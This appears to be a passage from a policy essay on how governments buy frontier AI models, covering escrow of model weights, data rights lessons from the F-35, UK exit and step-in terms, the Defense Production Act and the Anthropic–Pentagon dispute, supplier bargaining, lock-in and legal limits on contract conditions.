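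3. If a release event occurs, the city asks the agent for the deposit. Escode's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021) lists three standard events: a breach of the licence agreement, bankruptcy, and a failure to carry on business normally. If the company has only stopped providing proper support, it usually gets 30 to 60 days to improve, according to Codekeeper's *Managing software escrow release conditions*. The company can typically object to a release, and the agent then keeps the deposit until the two sides resolve the dispute.
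4. The city gets a licence to use the deposit for limited purposes, such as repairing and updating the program for its own use.

The city then has to recreate the company's programming environment, build the program and install it. Parts of the program may be missing. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* explains that a supplier may have no right to deposit components it licensed from other companies. Cloud software is even harder to recover because the code may not run without the supplier's live systems, according to Vaquill's *Source code escrow*.

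There seem to be no public figures on how often escrow agents release deposits, or on how many released deposits work. Most warnings about unusable deposits come from companies that sell verification. These warnings are a good reason to test a deposit, but they don't show how often deposits fail.

### What a frontier model deposit would need

To run a frontier model without its developer, an agency would need much more than source code.

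| Component | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | They produce the answers |
| Inference code | It runs the weights efficiently on particular chips |
| Safety classifiers | These separate models block dangerous requests and answers |
| Configuration | Hidden instructions and settings shape how the model behaves |
| Documentation | It covers known weaknesses, test results and how to deploy the model |
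| Computing capacity | Large models need many specialised chips |
| Skilled staff | They run the model, watch for misuse and fix faults |

An escrow agent can store files, but the agency would have to arrange its own computing capacity and staff to run the model. The agency would also have to check that the deposit included the safety classifiers, because without them the model would work but have weaker safeguards than the commercial service.

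An escrow deposit would go out of date quickly. Developers replace their models every few months, and they may update their classifiers whenever someone finds a new way around them. A classifier deposited in March might not block a workaround discovered in June. Annual verification would be far too infrequent, since the developer could replace the model more than once between checks.

The deposit would also give thieves another copy to steal. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief with enough chips could run it without the classifiers and train away its refusals. The agent could encrypt the deposit and split the key with the developer, so that neither could open it alone. But a developer that opposed a release could then withhold its part of the key, unless a court or another trusted party held a copy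 of that part.

Developers have strong reasons to resist escrow even if the escrow agent's security is excellent. The weights are among their most valuable assets, and nobody can reliably undo a mistaken release. A release could also let the government use the model in ways the developer had refused to allow. That risk might matter more than the financial loss to a company like Anthropic, which gave up Pentagon business to keep two usage restrictions.

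No published government contract or official proposal appears to place a frontier model's weights in escrow. An unpublished one could exist, because agencies rarely publish their AI contracts in full.

### Keeping the service running

In the earlier example of a $40 million order, the agency terminated the contract after the developer loosened a safety filter. If a complete deposit from before the change had been available, the agency could have kept using the stricter version. Its threat to terminate would have been more believable because it could have ended the order without losing access to the model.

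The contract would have to make termination for cause a trigger for releasing the model from escrow, and the developer would probably dispute the release. If the dispute took three months and installing the model took another, the agency would need a different model for four months, and by then it might not want the old one back. It could prepare for a termination more cheaply than through escrow by keeping a second supplier under contract or an open-weight model ready as a fallback.

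Escrow makes more sense for a model that is hard to replace. For example, an intelligence agency might spend a year customising a model and getting approval to use it on a classified network. Even an outdated copy could then be valuable, provided the agency had already tested its ability to run the model.

### Preserving evidence and inspecting the model

Escrow is better suited to preserving evidence. If a government chatbot tells a member of the public how to make a poison, investigators will want to know whether the answer was a fluke or a regular fault. A model's output is usually partly random, so they might repeat the request 10,000 times. If they got 50 dangerous answers, they could estimate a failure rate of 0.5%. They would need the weights, classifiers and configuration that were in use at the time of the incident, which the developer may have since replaced.

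To avoid creating another copy of the weights, the developer could keep the files and deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from their contents. If anyone alters a file, its hash changes, so investigators could later confirm that they had the original version. A hash doesn't stop the developer from deleting the files, so the contract should also require it to keep each version for a fixed period, such as three years.

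Escrow adds little for an inspector examining a model for hidden abilities. The inspector needs a working copy, powerful computers and specialised tools, which the developer already has and an escrow agent normally doesn't. Working at the developer's offices, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, also lets the inspector read training records and interview employees. Here too, a hash could confirm that the inspector is examining the version the agency uses.

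### Who may use the technology

In US defence contracts, the government's data rights depend mainly on who paid to develop the technology, as GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains. The main categories are below.

| Licence | When it usually applies | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use and share the material for any purpose |
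| Government purpose rights | The government and the supplier both paid | Share it with other contractors for government work, usually with unlimited rights after five years |
| Limited rights (data) or restricted rights (software) | The supplier paid | Use it within the government and share it only in narrow cases |
| Commercial software licence | The supplier also sells the software to the public | Use it on the supplier's usual terms, if they comply with federal law |
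| Specifically negotiated rights | The parties agree on something different | Whatever they agree, within legal limits |

The government also gets unlimited rights to data it needs to operate and maintain equipment, whoever paid for it, but not to detailed manufacturing or process data. Officials told GAO that repairs often require that kind of data, so the government and its contractors argue about which rule applies.

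A licence is of little use if the government never receives the files, so the contract must also list what the supplier has to deliver. Someone then has to check the deliveries. Officials on the Navy's F/A-18 fighter programme sampled 5% of the files in each delivery and rejected about 80% of deliveries because the contractor had marked files improperly.

A frontier developer typically trains its general model with its own money and sells access to the public, so an agency usually gets a commercial licence without the weights. An agency that pays for a customised version can negotiate broader rights to the changes, but those changes may be useless without the general model.

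### What missing data cost the F-35

Early in the F-35 programme, the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin control of the fighter's intellectual property. It also gave up the ability to maintain the jets itself or invite other companies to do it, Inside Defense reported. GAO has documented the results for more than a decade.

GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) found that the military was sending 73% of components back to their manufacturers for repair. Military workshops took 72 days on average to repair a component, and officials said the manufacturers took more than twice as long. Disputes over technical data had delayed some of the workshops' planned repair work until about 2028. The military also wanted to maintain the jet's software, which has more than 8 million lines of code, but it had never acquired the source code it needed.

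Maintenance crews could depend on a contractor even for simple jobs like looking up part numbers, which were in a Lockheed database the crews couldn't open. At 10 of the 14 bases that answered a survey question about this, crews had to ask a contractor for the numbers at least half the time. One unit had to fly a manufacturer's representative to a ship by helicopter to fix an ejection seat.

Between 2018 and 2020, the estimated cost of an F-35 spending category that includes contractor support rose by $68 billion, or about 61%. Officials blamed the programme's continued reliance on contractor labour. Missing data was part of the problem, but the programme office said a lack of funding was the main reason for the delays in setting up military workshops.

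GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. Scarce parts, corrosion and the delivery of unfinished jets contributed. The Pentagon's recovery plan would cost $13.7 billion more than it had budgeted through 2031, but GAO found that the plan didn't address access to technical data. GAO first recommended a long-term strategy for the jet's intellectual property in 2014, and the programme released one in July 2025.

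Missing data also prevents competition, because a rival can't bid to repair equipment without the information it needs. Each of the five weapons programmes in the 2025 GAO review depended on a single supplier for some maintenance. The Army never obtained full data rights for the basic Stryker armoured vehicle, and in 2024 it signed a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without competition. The Army did get a complete set of technical data under an earlier contract to fit a new gun system to the Stryker, for which it gave higher scores to bidders that offered more data rights.

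Pentagon specialists told GAO that programmes have the most leverage to obtain data early in the buying process. An agency buying AI could similarly give credit to bidders that promise to preserve old model versions or help it move to a competitor. It should be less willing to pay for the weights, because a frontier model, unlike an F-35 that may fly for 30 years, may be outdated before its first annual contract ends.

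### Britain's exit and step-in terms

The UK government's Model Services Contract, a template for large and complex services, provides for continuity of service without requiring the supplier to hand over all its technology. The supplier must write an exit plan soon after the contract starts and keep it up to date. When the contract ends, the supplier must help move the service to the department or a new supplier, and may have to keep providing it during the move.

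The template also gives the department step-in rights, which let it temporarily take over some or all of the service, itself or through another company. It can step in after a serious failure by the supplier, in an emergency, or when health or safety is at serious risk. The department can normally deduct the cost of stepping in from what it pays the supplier.

If an integrator were running a benefits chatbot badly, the department could take over its daily operation and keep getting the model from its developer, if the licence allowed this. If the model itself were dangerous, the department could restrict the chatbot to a few topics, add a filter or switch it off. It couldn't retrain the model, because taking over the chatbot wouldn't give it the weights or the developer's engineers.

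The exit plan may be more useful for AI. The contract could require the supplier to hand over the chatbot's instructions, test questions, usage records and any data used to customise it. With these, the department could test a replacement before terminating the contract. The supplier would know the department could leave, and the developer wouldn't have to give anyone its weights.

### Hosting the model on government systems

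A government can avoid waiting for an escrow release by running the model on systems it controls from the start. Anthropic, for example, could not change or shut down the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, though the Pentagon still needed a licence to keep using it lawfully.

This arrangement makes it harder for the developer to watch for misuse or respond to a newly discovered weakness. OpenAI chose a different one for its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. According to Tillipman, the company said it would provide its models only through the cloud and keep control of its "safety stack", the systems that monitor and restrict how the models are used. It also said that it could update its classifiers and that its own security-cleared staff would be involved.

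Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because software can block a prohibited use as it happens, while a contract claim comes afterwards. She also asks what happens if the safety stack blocks something that the "any lawful use" term allows. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests that the Pentagon would want the block removed.

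Hosting therefore helps safety only if the government wants the safeguards. A cautious agency could keep the model fixed at a tested version and add its own classifiers, while another might remove the developer's filters. An agency with direct access to the weights could also try to train away the model's refusals.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The government regularly uses this priority power. During a major cyberattack, for example, it could order an AI developer to process government requests before those of other customers.

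Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government used this power to ration metals during the Korean War but has barely used it since. The original law also included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Officials would therefore need some other legal authority to seize a model's weights.

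Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted in August included an extension. The administration was still announcing projects under the Act in October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), so at least some of its powers seem to have remained in force after the deadline.

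### The threat to Anthropic

Rozenshtein considers two orders the government might have given if it had carried out its February 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic.

The government could have demanded the existing model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions. It would have argued that this was the same product on different terms, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could have replied that it offered no unrestricted version to anyone, so the government was demanding a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

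An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend. Under the Act's regulations, a company can normally reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could have pointed out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining violated its right to free speech, though it is unsettled how that right applies to AI models.

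According to Lawfare, the government had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February, when it announced the supply chain designation instead. Courts therefore never decided how far the Act reaches. Rozenshtein notes that the two measures were hard to reconcile, because the designation treated Claude as a security risk while the threat treated it as essential to national defence. The threat may still have pressured Anthropic, since disobeying an order under the Act can be a crime, but the company refused to give up its restrictions.

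### Ordering a safer model

An order to deliver a model gives the government the same weights, with the same faults. If Claude gives dangerous answers to one in every 10,000 requests of a certain kind, it will give them just as often to a customer whose order takes priority.

The government could try ordering safety work instead. If a developer already tested models for customers, the priority power might move a government test ahead of theirs. A developer that didn't offer testing could normally reject the order. An order to add safeguards through retraining would raise the same legal question as an order to remove them, namely whether the Act lets the government demand a product that doesn't exist yet.

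Even a lawful order would depend on the developer's engineers, who would know much more than officials about how to make the model safer. Officials might not notice if the engineers did only the minimum. The Act also protects companies from liability for what they do to comply with its orders, so a developer might have less reason to worry about any harm the compelled model caused.

The government has already used a different part of the Act, the information-gathering power in Title VII, for AI safety. In a 2023 order, President Biden used it to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, their protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump later revoked the order. Unlike a procurement clause, it applied to developers whether or not they sold anything to the government, but it didn't require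 them to fix the dangers they reported.

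## Few suppliers and who depends on whom

The US government considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because it wanted a particular model on its own terms. A buyer with good alternatives rarely needs such a threat, because it can buy elsewhere. The prospect of losing a customer gives the buyer leverage only if the supplier wants to keep the business and the buyer can do without the supplier's product. Government contracts make up a tiny share of the leading AI developers' revenue, and agencies can find it hard to give up a model that their staff use every day.

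### The government as a small customer

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI companies each had a ceiling of $200 million. If the Pentagon spent the full amount on each agreement over two years, each company would receive $25 million a quarter. The table compares this with revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

| Supplier | Quarterly revenue | $25 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 0.25% |
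| Anthropic | About $17 billion | 0.15% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 0.08% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | $127.6 billion | 0.02% |

The first two revenue figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). They may not be directly comparable because, according to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently. The other two come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At the reported rate, Alphabet takes in $25 million about every 26 minutes.

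The value of a single agreement excludes what other agencies and integrators spend. In March 2026, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue that year from Defense Department work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The company had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the whole public sector but cut its estimate to about $350 million, according to a summary of the filings in AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*. Even $500 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

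Some individual orders are very small. A State Department bureau placed an $18,960 order with Anthropic in February 2026, the month President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).

A public fight with the government can also make a supplier's other customers wary. Two financial firms refused to close deals with Anthropic worth a combined $80 million without the right to cancel unilaterally, according to AllMind. In its prospectus that autumn, Anthropic warned investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported.

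Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, and grew another 47% the next quarter. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, and a court had blocked the broadest measures by the end of March. Still, the company could survive losing its Pentagon business.

Defence contractors have much more to lose. Lockheed Martin gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the US government, and no other customer could replace it. Even so, Lockheed's F-35 delivery delays grew while the Pentagon was withholding money from it.

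### A simple bargaining model

Suppose a supplier cares only about money. It will comply with a safety obligation if:

**cost of complying < chance of punishment × loss if punished**

The government, for its part, will punish a breach only if:

**harm avoided > cost of switching to another supplier**

Suppose a safeguard would cost the supplier $30 million, and losing the contract would cost it $10 million in profit. The supplier will refuse to add the safeguard even if it is certain to lose the contract. Now suppose that refusing also carries a 10% chance that the government will exclude the supplier from all public work, which would cost it $500 million. The expected loss from exclusion is $50 million, so complying is cheaper. Any chance of exclusion above 6% would make complying cheaper, even without counting the lost contract.

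Suppose dropping the supplier would avoid $60 million of harm. The government is then better off tolerating the breach if switching costs $80 million, and better off switching if it costs $20 million.

The supplier can make the same calculation. If it believes switching would cost the government $80 million, it will treat the 10% chance of exclusion as close to zero and refuse to add the safeguard. Cutting the switching cost to $20 million could change the supplier's decision, even though the safeguard's cost and the penalty stay the same. An agency usually has more control over its switching costs than over the size of a penalty.

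The result also depends on whose harm the agency counts. If $50 million of the $60 million in harm falls on people outside the agency, an official who looks only at the agency's budget will count $10 million and won't spend even $20 million to avoid it. This makes it harder to enforce promises that mainly protect the public, such as promises to prevent the theft of model weights.

The agency could also pay part of the cost of the safeguard. If it contributed $25 million of the $30 million, the supplier would pay only $5 million, less than the $10 million it would lose with the contract. This might be a good deal for an agency that would have to spend $80 million to switch suppliers, but other suppliers might then expect payment for safeguards they would otherwise have provided for free.

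The model leaves out the government's reputation and the developer's convictions. A government might accept a loss from switching suppliers once to convince other suppliers that it will carry out its threats. Anthropic kept its two usage restrictions despite the designation, and a developer that believes in a safeguard may add it without any threat.

### How defence lost most of its suppliers

In February 2022 the Pentagon reported that the number of US aerospace and defence prime contractors, the companies that sign the main contracts for weapons, had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. The number of tactical missile suppliers had fallen from 13 to three, and the number of fixed-wing aircraft suppliers from eight to three. The government had encouraged many of the mergers. In 1993 Pentagon officials told industry executives at a dinner, later nicknamed the Last Supper, that shrinking budgets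 could not support all their companies.

A government with so few suppliers may be unable to give up even one of them, which is why the Air Force kept waiving its suspension of Boeing's rocket units. The shortage of rivals protected Boeing even though the government was one of its most important customers. A frontier AI developer has a further advantage because it does not need the government's money.

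Agencies buying AI have more choice of suppliers than agencies buying rockets. In spring 2026 the Pentagon chose seven AI vendors, not including Anthropic, according to the Robo Rhythms blog post *The Pentagon Just Picked Seven AI Vendors and Anthropic Wasn’t One*. An agency can also try a rival's chatbot in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a fighter jet that hasn't been built.

However, agencies may have less choice than the number of vendors suggests. Eyre points out in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* that many contractors sell AI services to agencies, but most of the computing power comes from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for designing the most important chips. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. An agency that switches from one company's model to another's may still depend on the same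 cloud provider.

### Horizon and the cost of leaving

The UK Post Office kept extending its contract for Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system, which had contributed to a national scandal. Branches began using Horizon in 1999. Its faults made money appear to be missing, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, in cases that relied on Horizon data. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls.

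The Post Office later extended the contract three times, to March 2024, March 2025 and March 2026. It had tried to move Horizon to Amazon's cloud but gave up, and the replacement system it was building ran late and over budget. More than 11,000 branches needed Horizon to serve customers, so the Post Office couldn't simply turn it off.

The Post Office's dependence on Fujitsu explains the later contract extensions better than the earlier failures. For most of Horizon's first two decades, the Post Office insisted the system was reliable and prosecuted many of the branch operators itself. It did not want to punish Fujitsu while it denied there was a fault, and the branch operators, who suffered most, did not manage the contract. A cheaper exit from the contract would not have helped much until the Post Office accepted that the system was faulty.

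Software licences can also raise the cost of leaving a supplier. GAO reported in November 2024 that restrictive licences had increased cloud costs or limited the choice of cloud company at five of the six agencies it examined. Some vendors charged extra if an agency ran their software on a competitor's cloud. Others made agencies buy a licence again when they moved software they already owned to the cloud.

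AI suppliers could use similar terms. A company that sells both cloud computing and a frontier model could charge more for the model when it runs on a rival's servers. An agency that had moved its records to the company's cloud would then pay more to use any other model, even if that model's developer charged the same price.

### From a dollar to usage pricing

GSA's first OneGov deals made frontier AI almost free for agencies. In August 2025 OpenAI offered each agency a year of ChatGPT for $1, and Anthropic made a similar offer. Google and xAI charged $0.42 to $0.47, and Microsoft offered its Copilot chatbot free for a year, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*.

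*Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (Edwards, 2025) warned that the low prices would lead agencies to adopt AI faster and more widely, leaving the government reliant on a few companies. A year later, OpenAI said more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT.

The suppliers then began charging by use. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) describes an agreement under which agencies pay half the usual price for what their staff use, with no minimum spend. OpenAI also waived a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. In late October 2026 GSA announced a similar agreement with Anthropic, with a 40% discount. That agreement replaced an offer of $1 per user.

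Suppose an agency has 50,000 users who each use $20 of AI a month at the normal price. With a 50% discount, the agency pays $6 million a year, compared with $50,000 at a dollar a user. The supplier has 120 times as much revenue to lose, and the agency can stop using the model without breaking the agreement because it has promised no minimum. Usage pricing therefore gives the agency more leverage in theory.

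The agency may still struggle to use that leverage if its staff have spent a year building the model into their work. Its budget is also harder to plan. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that usage pricing makes costs difficult to predict. An agency that runs out of money for AI in August might have to limit its use even if it is satisfied with the supplier.

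The promotional offers also let an agency try several companies' models for almost nothing and learn which ones could replace each other. Agencies that did so should be less dependent on any one supplier than those that gave everyone the first free chatbot.

### Leaving Claude and going back

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had several AI suppliers when the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude. It had rolled out Claude to its staff a couple of months after ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. In early March 2026 it turned off Claude and told staff to use its other approved tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini.

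An employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, told NOTUS that nothing could replace Claude for serious scientific work, and that the department's decision to stop using it would wipe out 18 months of effort (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*). The FDA had spent a year training drug application reviewers to write prompts for Claude. This was one employee's opinion from the first days of the ban, so it is weak evidence of how the ban affected the whole department.

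The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that GSA also removed Anthropic from its shared AI platform and the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA reversed the decision on 3 April, after the California court blocked the president's order, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an update from the law firm Wiley.

On 19 October, HHS published a notice that it planned to award Anthropic a sole-source contract, meaning one without open competition, so that it could keep using Claude until it held a broader competition. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quoted Tillipman's criticism that HHS seemed to want to avoid the trouble of switching, which is "not a normal justification".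 She thought HHS appeared to be admitting in the notice that it depended on Claude.

Other companies' chatbots can also draft and summarise, and HHS staff already had access to some of them. But only Anthropic could provide continuity with the department's existing use of Claude. An agency can therefore have several suppliers and still be unwilling to drop one of them. The notice announced a plan rather than a signed contract, but a supplier that reads such a notice knows it is in a strong position to resist new safety terms.

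GSA announced its new Anthropic deal eight days later, while the Pentagon's remaining designation was still in force. The Pentagon had confirmed that designation in September, soon after the Commerce Secretary suggested that Anthropic and the president were "in tune", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Even the Pentagon reportedly kept using Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity after the ban, Robo Rhythms noted.

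These disagreements reduce the supplier's expected loss. In the bargaining model, a supplier that expected to keep 80% of its government-related business after an exclusion would risk losing $100 million instead of $500 million. At a 10% chance of punishment, its expected loss would be $10 million, so it would refuse the $30 million safeguard. The disagreements also give a developer some protection from a single department that wants to remove its safeguards.

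### Keeping a second supplier ready

HHS plans to replace its sole-source award with an agreement that lets it order from any of several AI companies. Such an agreement saves time when a supplier fails, but its value depends on whether the department has tested the alternatives on its own work.

An agency could send a tenth of its routine tasks to a second model, run its safety tests on both, and get security approval for both in advance. Suppose this costs $5 million a year for three years and reduces the cost of switching suppliers from $80 million to $20 million. The agency would spend $15 million to save $60 million if it had to switch, so the backup pays for itself when the chance of a switch within three years is above 25%. It may be worth having at lower odds because it also makes the first supplier less likely to break its promises.

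The second supplier should be independent of the first. If both models ran on the same cloud, an agency could lose access to both in a dispute with the cloud company. Eyre suggests requiring agencies to use more than one cloud company, to keep services running during a failure and to avoid giving one company a permanent advantage.

Eyre also recommends that agencies consider, before buying, whether they could build the system themselves or manage without AI. A benefits office that keeps enough trained staff to answer claimants' questions can turn off a dangerous chatbot without waiting for a replacement. Keeping those staff may be expensive, but a contract the office can't leave is expensive too.

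### Portability and shared platforms

Portability terms let an agency take its work to another supplier. They can require a handover like the one in a British exit plan, require files in a standard format, and ban egress fees, which some cloud companies charge customers for moving data out. Eyre also proposes non-discrimination rules that would require a cloud company to offer an agency the same prices and access as it gives its own AI division.

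Some of an agency's investment won't transfer as easily when it changes models. Instructions written for one model may work badly on another, and staff have to learn the new model's weaknesses. If FDA reviewers switched to Gemini, they could use their general skill at writing instructions, but they would still have to check its analysis of scientific studies from scratch.

An agency can switch suppliers more easily if its staff use a single platform that offers several companies' models. The FDA's platform, Elsa, already offered Gemini as well as Claude, so the agency could make Gemini the main model without replacing the system. Staff kept the same website and logins while they tried the new model.

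Platforms also let one official add or remove a model for many users. That would be useful if researchers discovered overnight that a model was helping users make poisons. But GSA's removal of Claude from its platform in March had nothing to do with a failed safety test, and agencies with no complaint about the model also lost their access to it through the platform.

### Buying together

Agencies can become more important customers by buying together. OpenAI said its new agreement extended access to about 23 million public workers, including those in state, local and tribal governments. If each of them used $5 of AI a month after the discount, OpenAI would receive $345 million a quarter, or about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue. That share is still small, but the amount is about 14 times the $25 million from a Pentagon agreement.

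So far, GSA seems to have used this bargaining power mainly to get better prices. The OpenAI agreement includes price protections, a duty to give GSA data on use and savings, and a review after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post about GSA's published summary. The agreement also includes GSA's AI terms on protecting government data. The published terms do not mention tests for dangerous capabilities or the security of model weights.

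GSA advertises about $1.4 billion in savings from its AI deals, and savings are much easier to announce than a lower risk of disaster. A joint buyer could make safety as easy to announce by asking for a test result in return for each year's renewal. The one-year review of the OpenAI deal would be a good time to ask, although OpenAI has no obligation to agree.

Joint buying also spreads mistakes. If GSA accepts weak terms, every agency that orders under the deal starts with them. An agency with unusual needs, such as a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, would still have to negotiate its own safeguards.

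### Open-weight models as a fallback

Once an agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can't withdraw or change it. The main drawback is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in performance by a few months.

That gap hardly matters for summarising letters or searching a handbook. For an agency that doesn't need the newest model, an open-weight model is a credible alternative to any closed supplier, and the agency doesn't have to wait for an escrow agent to release anything. It does need skilled staff and chips, though it can rent the chips. For work such as defending networks against AI-assisted attacks, being even a few months behind could be a serious disadvantage. Many agencies would also be reluctant to use an open-weight model from a Chinese company.

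Open-weight models improve the agency's bargaining position more than they improve public safety. The agency can choose its own filters and keep a tested version unchanged. But anyone else can download the same model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer may have no contract with the agency. A government that drops a closed supplier over a weak safeguard could end up using a model whose safeguards are easier for the public to remove.

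### When competition rewards fewer safeguards

Lower switching costs help a government enforce any demand it makes of a supplier, whether or not the demand improves safety. In the bargaining model, the "harm" could be a refusal that officials find inconvenient. If the Pentagon thinks a developer's restriction costs it $60 million in lost capability, it will keep the developer when switching costs $80 million and drop it when switching costs $20 million. A backup supplier makes it easier for an agency to leave a careless developer, but a reckless agency could also use one to replace a cautious developer.

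The Pentagon quickly found willing suppliers after Anthropic refused its terms. OpenAI announced a deal within hours. In late April 2026, Google signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose", according to the blog post *Anthropic vs Pentagon*. More than 950 Google employees signed an open letter against it. Competition let the Pentagon replace Anthropic's models but did not make Anthropic give up its restrictions.

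The replacements may still have had safeguards. OpenAI said it would keep control of the software that monitors and restricts its models. But any developer negotiating with the Pentagon now knows that a rival may accept a term it refuses. A company with less conviction than Anthropic, or more need for the money, might drop a safeguard before anyone asked.

Competition can weaken safety in ordinary civilian contracts even if nobody objects to safeguards. Suppose two developers offer similar models. One bids $42 million, including $2 million for dangerous-capability tests, and the other skips the tests and bids $40 million. If the agency chooses on price, the developer that skipped the tests wins. The agency can prevent this by requiring the tests in its solicitation, so that both developers have to include the cost and they compete on everything else.

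If the agency gives higher scores to bidders that report fewer dangerous answers, a developer can improve its score by looking for them less carefully. Running the same tests on every bidder's model would be fairer, and would give the agency results it could use later if it needed to switch suppliers.

The effect of a minimum standard for all bidders still depends on what the government puts in it. Hegseth's January 2026 directive on "any lawful use" also set a common term for every AI supplier to the Pentagon. A developer that wanted to keep stricter limits could not satisfy that term by offering a better or cheaper model.

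## Legal limits and objections to regulating AI by contract

A government with several willing suppliers can demand more of each one, but both US and EU law require the conditions in a public contract to relate to what the government is buying. Suppose the US government required its frontier model suppliers to test all their models for dangerous capabilities, including models that no agency buys. This would protect many more people than testing only the purchased models, but it would also be much easier to challenge in court.

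### The link to economy and efficiency

The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policies to make federal buying economical and efficient. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit held that a policy needs only a "sufficiently close nexus" to those two aims. The case concerned price and wage guidelines that President Carter had issued to slow inflation. Agencies had to reject a company that ignored the guidelines, even if its bid was the lowest. The court accepted the argument that lower inflation would eventually reduce the government's costs.

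The same court was just as lenient in *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003). President George W. Bush had ordered contractors to post notices at all their facilities telling workers that they did not have to join a union. The government argued that workers who know their rights are more productive. The judges conceded that the link "may seem attenuated" but upheld the order.

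The all-models rule would probably pass this test. Developers often build one model from another, so a danger in one may also exist in the version agencies use. Criminals could use a developer's other models to attack government networks. Both arguments are at least as direct as Carter's theory about inflation, and Bush's notices show that a condition can reach parts of a company that do no government work.

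Other courts have become much stricter since President Biden required contractors' staff to get vaccinated against Covid-19. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit held that the Act lets a president tell officials how to use powers Congress has already given them, but not give them new ones. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), the court criticised the D.C. Circuit's test because a rule could pass it even if it probably raised the government's costs. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also ruled against the mandate (*The Common Law Powers of the Presidency*). The Ninth Circuit upheld it but later vacated that decision as moot.

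A developer could probably defeat the all-models rule in the Eleventh Circuit unless the government found a specific provision that authorised it. The government would have a better chance in the Fifth Circuit, which changed course in *Texas v. Trump* (2025) and upheld Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. It held that a policy must be one the president considers necessary to carry out the Act, and must not conflict with the Act's provisions. President Trump revoked the minimum wage order the next month.

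A condition can also fail if it conflicts with another law. In *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down an order by President Clinton that barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced striking workers. Federal contractors and subcontractors employed about 26 million people, or 22% of the workforce, so the order would have changed labour relations across the country. Federal labour law gave employers the right to hire permanent replacements, and the court held that the president couldn't use contracts to remove that right. No federal law gives AI developers a similar right to skip safety tests. Executive Order 14409 keeps government testing before release voluntary, but a president can amend it.

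If an agency put the all-models condition into a single contract, a rival bidder could object that the agency doesn't need tests of models it will never use. Federal competition law allows restrictive conditions only if the agency needs them or another law authorises them. The agency also couldn't easily present those tests as part of the service it is buying, which is the simplest way to add a duty under commercial terms. *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that commercial buying rules are unsuited to AI used in important government decisions. It says agencies should instead use the slower rules for negotiated contracts, which leave more room for tailored duties on training and auditing.

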